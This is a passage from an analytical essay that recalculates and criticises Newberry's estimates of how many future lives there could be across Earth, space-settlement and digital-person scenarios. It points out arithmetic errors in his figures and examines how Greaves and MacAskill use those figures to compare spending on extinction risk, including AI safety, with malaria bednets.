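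The 10% is borrowed from Raftery and Ševčíková, whose forecast covers fewer than three of the 10,000 centuries. Fertility could recover by 2300 and fall again in 2500, or recover for the first time in 3000. A population also wouldn't stay at 11 billion by luck. If each generation were just 1% smaller than the last, 11 billion people would shrink to one in about 70,000 years. If each were 1% larger, there would be more than 1,000 billion people within 14,000 years. A population that lasts a million years therefore needs something to stop both long-term growth and long-term decline. Crowding would eventually stop growth, but nobody has identified what would reliably stop decline.

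A smaller population might also be easier to destroy. Geruso and Spears imagine an asteroid that will kill everyone unless humanity pays a fixed cost to deflect it. If incomes per person are the same, a 0.1% tax on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a 50% tax on 10 million. A smaller population would also have fewer specialists and produce fewer new ideas. But humanity survived most of its history with far fewer people than today, and some human-made dangers, which Geruso and Spears leave out of their example, might shrink along with the population.

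The risk of a small population lowers the expected number of lives, but only an extreme risk would reduce it to tens of billions. Suppose births have a 50% chance of ever recovering, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving until they do, and the population then settles at only 3 billion. Over a million years, the expected number of lives would still be 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × 10^13, or about 7.5 trillion.

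## How much do space settlement and digital persons add, and do the numbers hold up?

For life beyond Earth, Newberry uses the same multiplication with new inputs, because we can learn little from fossils and population projections about a species that has left its planet. He sets a lower and an upper bound on how long humanity would last, takes the midpoint, and calculates the population from the energy available. The table below gives his figures, which he rounds to powers of ten. The last column shows the product of the more detailed numbers in his text.

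| Scenario | Duration in centuries (printed) | Lives per century (printed) | Future lives (printed) | Future lives (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| Earth, digital | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Solar System, digital | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 | 2.5 × 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 | 5 × 10^40 |
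| Milky Way, digital | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 | 2.5 × 10^44 |
| Affectable universe | 10^10 | 10^35 | 10^45 | 2 × 10^50 |
| Affectable universe, digital | 10^10 | 10^44 | 10^54 | 2 × 10^54 |

### From sunlight to lives

For the Solar System, Newberry's durations range from the million years he uses for Earth to the five billion years before the Sun becomes a red giant. He assumes every duration in between is equally likely, so the average is about 2.5 billion years, or 25 million centuries. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth. If Earth's share can support 11 billion people, the Sun's whole output could support about 2 × 10^19. Over 25 million centuries, that gives 5 × 10^26 lives, which he rounds up to 10^27.

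An even spread between such distant bounds is a strong assumption, because it gives humanity a 98% chance of lasting more than 100 million years once it has settled the Solar System. But the shape of the distribution matters surprisingly little. If each tenfold range of durations were equally likely instead, the average would still be about 590 million years, because the longest futures contribute most of it.

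Newberry considers gamma-ray bursts, nearby supernovae and vacuum collapse (a hypothetical change in the state of space that would destroy everything it reached), and finds them too rare to affect the result. Human-made risk matters far more, but he leaves it out of this estimate. Settlement would protect humanity from an asteroid that hit Earth, but not necessarily from a war between settlements. For humanity to survive an average of 2.5 billion years, the total extinction risk must be about 1 in 25 million per century. If it were 1% per century, a full Solar System would hold only about 2 × 10^21 lives, 250,000 times fewer.

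Humanity would also have to survive long enough to fill the Solar System. Newberry notes that settlement could take hundreds of thousands of years, which is still short compared with the billions of years that follow. If extinction risk were 1% per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving the first 100,000 years.

Newberry's population figure is cautious in that it allows each person about 16 million watts of sunlight, when a human body runs on roughly 100 watts. But it is also very ambitious, because humanity would have to surround the Sun with collectors and use everything it emits. His evidence that settlement is possible consists mainly of robotic probes and proposals for a base on Mars. He adds that no known law of physics rules out settlement on the full scale. This is a good reason to give the scenario some credence, but it leaves open whether that should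 be 10% or one in a million.

For the Milky Way, Newberry's upper bound on duration is the end of star formation, about ten trillion years from now. He halves the midpoint, five trillion years, to allow for vacuum collapse. He estimates the population by multiplying the Solar System's by the number of stars in the galaxy, at least 100 billion. For the affectable universe, he also multiplies by the number of galaxies humanity might reach, treating every number between about 80 (the size of our local group of galaxies) and 20 billion as equally likely.

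### Digital persons

Newberry estimates the number of digital persons from the human brain's power use, about 20 watts. He assumes that computers could produce a conscious mind with the same power, and that 1% of the available sunlight would go to such minds. On Earth, this gives about 140 trillion minds at a time and about 10^18 lives over a million years. These minds would need about 1,700 terawatts, more than eighty times the power humanity uses today.

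If digital persons are possible, they add more to the number of future lives on Earth than any plausible change in birth rates. A 1 in 10,000 chance that Earth fills up with them for a million years would add as many expected lives as Newberry's Earth-bound estimate.

Newberry's evidence that digital persons are possible is weak and now dated. It comes from two surveys of AI researchers. In the 2016 survey, more than 300 experts on average gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform human workers at every task by 2025, and a 50% chance by 2061. In the 2014 survey, the median expert was 90% sure that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2075, while 16.5% said there was no year by which they would be that sure. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and AI has become far more capable since they were conducted.

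The surveys also covered only what AI will be able to do, not whether it will be conscious, and a machine might do every human job without experiencing anything. Newberry accepts that digital persons are less likely than capable AI, but he doesn't argue that capable AI would be conscious. He says only that he knows of no compelling reason to think digital persons impossible. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) say that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow consciousness in computers, and that such beings could plausibly matter at least as much as humans. Philosophers who think consciousness depends on biology would disagree. But even giving digital consciousness a one in ten chance would lower the digital estimates by only a factor of ten.

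Newberry treats digital persons and space settlement as independent developments. He recognises that this is cautious, because machines would be much easier to send between stars than human bodies. If the two tend to occur together, the largest scenarios become more likely. For example, if each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 10,000. If one always came with the other, it would be 1%, a hundred times higher.

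### Errors in the printed figures

The biggest error is in the Milky Way's biological population. Multiplying 2 × 10^19 lives per century by 10^11 stars gives 2 × 10^30, but Newberry prints 10^25, which is about 200,000 times too low. He carries the mistake into the affectable universe, whose population he calculates from the Milky Way's. The digital figures are multiplied correctly, from 10^23 lives per century to 10^34. The error therefore makes digital persons seem far more important in the galaxy than his assumptions imply. Their ratio to biological humans should stay the same, because both populations are multiplied by the same number of stars. In his printed figures, however, digital persons outnumber biological humans by about 10,000 to one on Earth and in the Solar System, but by a billion to one in the Milky Way.

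Several smaller figures also disagree:

- The Milky Way holds 10^35 future lives in the text and 10^36 in the table.
- Newberry says that the affectable universe has the same duration as the Milky Way, but gives 2.5 trillion years for one and 50 trillion for the other.
- The expected number of reachable galaxies is 4 billion in one place and 8 billion in another, although the midpoint of his range is 10 billion.
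- The text gives Earth's sunlight as 1,730 terawatts, of which 1% would support fewer than a trillion minds at 20 watts each. The printed 140 trillion comes from a footnote that uses 170,000 terawatts, which is about right, and 12 watts per mind.

Most of these discrepancies are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, but the results of the Monte Carlo model are harder to excuse. Newberry built the model in Guesstimate, an online tool for calculating with uncertain numbers, and gives one worked example, for "an extremely conservative reader". This reader puts the chance of settling the Solar System at 1 in 10,000 and the chance of settling anything larger at zero. She expects a trillionth of humanity's resources to support digital persons, and thinks the resources needed for one biological life could support a billion digital lives.

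Newberry's multiplier for digital persons is

1 − f + f × e

where f is the share of resources that goes to digital persons and e is how many digital lives could replace one biological life. Here f is 10^−12 and e is 10^9, so the factor is about 1.001 and digital persons add a tenth of one percent. The Solar System contributes 10^−4 × 10^27, or 10^23 lives, and Earth's 10^14 is negligible beside that. Newberry prints 10^28. The printed inputs do not yield the printed output, which is 100,000 times too high. It is even ten times higher than the number this reader would get if she were certain that humanity would fill the Solar System.

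Errors of this size are easy to miss when every number is huge. In the forum thread *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, readers found that one of Bostrom's published calculations was too low by a factor of ten billion.

Newberry's headline figure of 10^30 cannot be checked in the same way, because he gives no credences for it. It is lower than his own arguments suggest. A credence of only 10^−15 in a Milky Way full of digital persons would give 10^30 expected lives. Without digital persons, a one in a million chance of filling the Milky Way would give the same number, even with his mistaken figure of 10^36 lives. Yet Newberry writes that it would be overconfident to think humanity will never leave the Solar System, and "unduly sceptical" to think intergalactic travel close to impossible. A reader who agreed, and gave a 1% chance that biological humans will fill the affectable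 universe, would get 10^43 expected lives from his printed table.

Politicians and philosophers have used these figures anyway. In *The economics of human extinction*, an Australian Treasury lecture from May 2026, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh cited Newberry for the suggestion that there "could be" a billion billion future people for everyone who has ever lived. Leigh presents an expected number as a possible one, and the possible number is far larger. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite a range of 10^18 to 10^45 lives and warn readers to be very cautious about it.

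None of these errors affects the Earth-bound estimate of 10^14, which uses neither the star count nor the model.

### Why the largest scenario dominates

Newberry's scenarios differ in size by up to forty orders of magnitude, while the probabilities people give them usually differ by far less, so the largest scenario tends to account for most of the expected number of lives. If a reader is almost certain that humanity will stay on Earth, but gives a one in a billion chance to an affectable universe full of digital persons, that small chance contributes 10^45 expected lives, compared with 10^14 from the Earth scenario. Changing her assumptions about fertility, asteroids or how long mammal species last would have almost no effect on the total.

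Greaves and MacAskill make the same point about Newberry's scenarios, and defend giving the larger ones some weight. They ask whether you would be more surprised to learn that our civilization had spread across many solar systems or to win the lottery. Most people would find the lottery win more surprising, which suggests a credence in such a spread well above one in a hundred million. The comparison works less well for Newberry's scenarios, in which humanity fills the whole galaxy for trillions of years. Settling a few dozen star systems for ten thousand years would also count as spreading across many solar systems, but would add far fewer lives.

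Because the largest scenarios dominate the expected total, leaving one out can matter more than any error within a scenario. Newberry counts only energy from starlight, but he notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, and that an advanced civilization might get more energy by feeding matter into black holes. A 1% chance of getting a thousand times more energy this way would raise the expected total about elevenfold. There is no obvious point to stop looking for larger possibilities, so the expected number partly depends on how far the estimator chose to look.

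Many people think that decisions should not depend on tiny probabilities of vast outcomes. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (2021)* quotes a Vox journalist who attended a conference on charity at Google. People there told him that even a tiny reduction in the risk from AI was worth more than fighting poverty, because 10^52 future people might depend on it. He replied that the same logic could justify almost anything, such as paying a wizard who promises to save humanity with a spell. If 10^30 lives are at stake, a 1 in 10^20 chance that the wizard is telling the truth is worth ten billion lives in expectation.

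Someone can accept this objection to acting on the expected number and still agree that the number is correct. The objection applies fully to a total that rests on a credence of 10^−15, because nobody has evidence that could distinguish that credence from 10^−20, yet the choice changes the total by a factor of 100,000. It applies much less to a reader who gives settling the Milky Way a 1% chance, since people routinely insure themselves against less likely events.

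The Earth-bound estimate can also depend on a fairly small probability, such as the 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years that Thornley uses in his *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. But engineers and regulators often take much smaller risks than that seriously.

### What the choice of number changes

Greaves and MacAskill use Newberry's work to defend strong longtermism, the claim that what matters most about our present choices is how they affect the far future. Their working paper, which later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), reproduces six of his scenarios, including the mistaken population for the Milky Way. Their conclusions do not depend on that figure, because they use three much lower totals. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24 future lives, and a 0.1% credence that people will fill the Solar System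 is enough to reach that number. For readers who distrust speculative scenarios, they repeat their calculations with 10^18 and with Newberry's Earth-bound 10^14.

They compare spending on the far future with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For each way of reducing extinction risk, they estimate how much $100 lowers the risk and multiply that by the number of future lives. The last column, calculated from their inputs, gives the number of future lives needed for the spending to do as much good as bednets.

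| Spending | Lives per $100 at 10^24 | At 10^18 | At 10^14 | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10^10 |

Whether asteroid detection does more good than bednets depends on the number of future lives. The chance that an undetected asteroid at least 10 km across hits Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion, so each $100 lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10^−19. This spending is almost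 a thousand times worse than bednets if there are 10^14 future lives, but about ten times better if there are 10^18.

NASA's earlier survey was much more cost-effective. It found most of the large asteroids for only $71 million, so it beats bednets even at 10^14 future lives. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction over the century, which $250 billion would reduce by 1%. On those assumptions, preparedness is slightly less cost-effective than bednets at 10^14 lives, but the difference is too small to mean much. If lives last 80 years instead of 100, Newberry's Earth-bound total rises to almost exactly the break-even point.

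Even with 10^14 future lives, AI safety comes out 4,000 times better than bednets, and it would match them with only 25 billion. That is close to the totals Geruso and Spears calculate for a world where fertility stays low forever. The case for AI safety therefore hardly depends on Newberry's estimate, but it does depend on two of Greaves and MacAskill's own judgements: that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent such a catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

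The first judgement has some support, since the median AI researcher in a survey they cite put the risk at 5%. They cite no evidence for the second, and acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. With 10^14 future lives, AI safety would do no better than bednets if $1 billion prevented only one in 400,000 of the catastrophes. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on the problem was spending under $30 million a year on it, and they call this neglect crucial to their argument.

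The calculations also involve small probabilities, because $100 is very unlikely to affect whether humanity survives. The odds can be much better for a whole society, which can spend far more. On Greaves and MacAskill's numbers, $1 billion for AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, while the full $1.2 billion for asteroid detection has about a 1 in 300 billion chance of preventing extinction. Someone who ignores chances below one in a million would still fund the AI work, but would reject the asteroid search however many people the future might hold.
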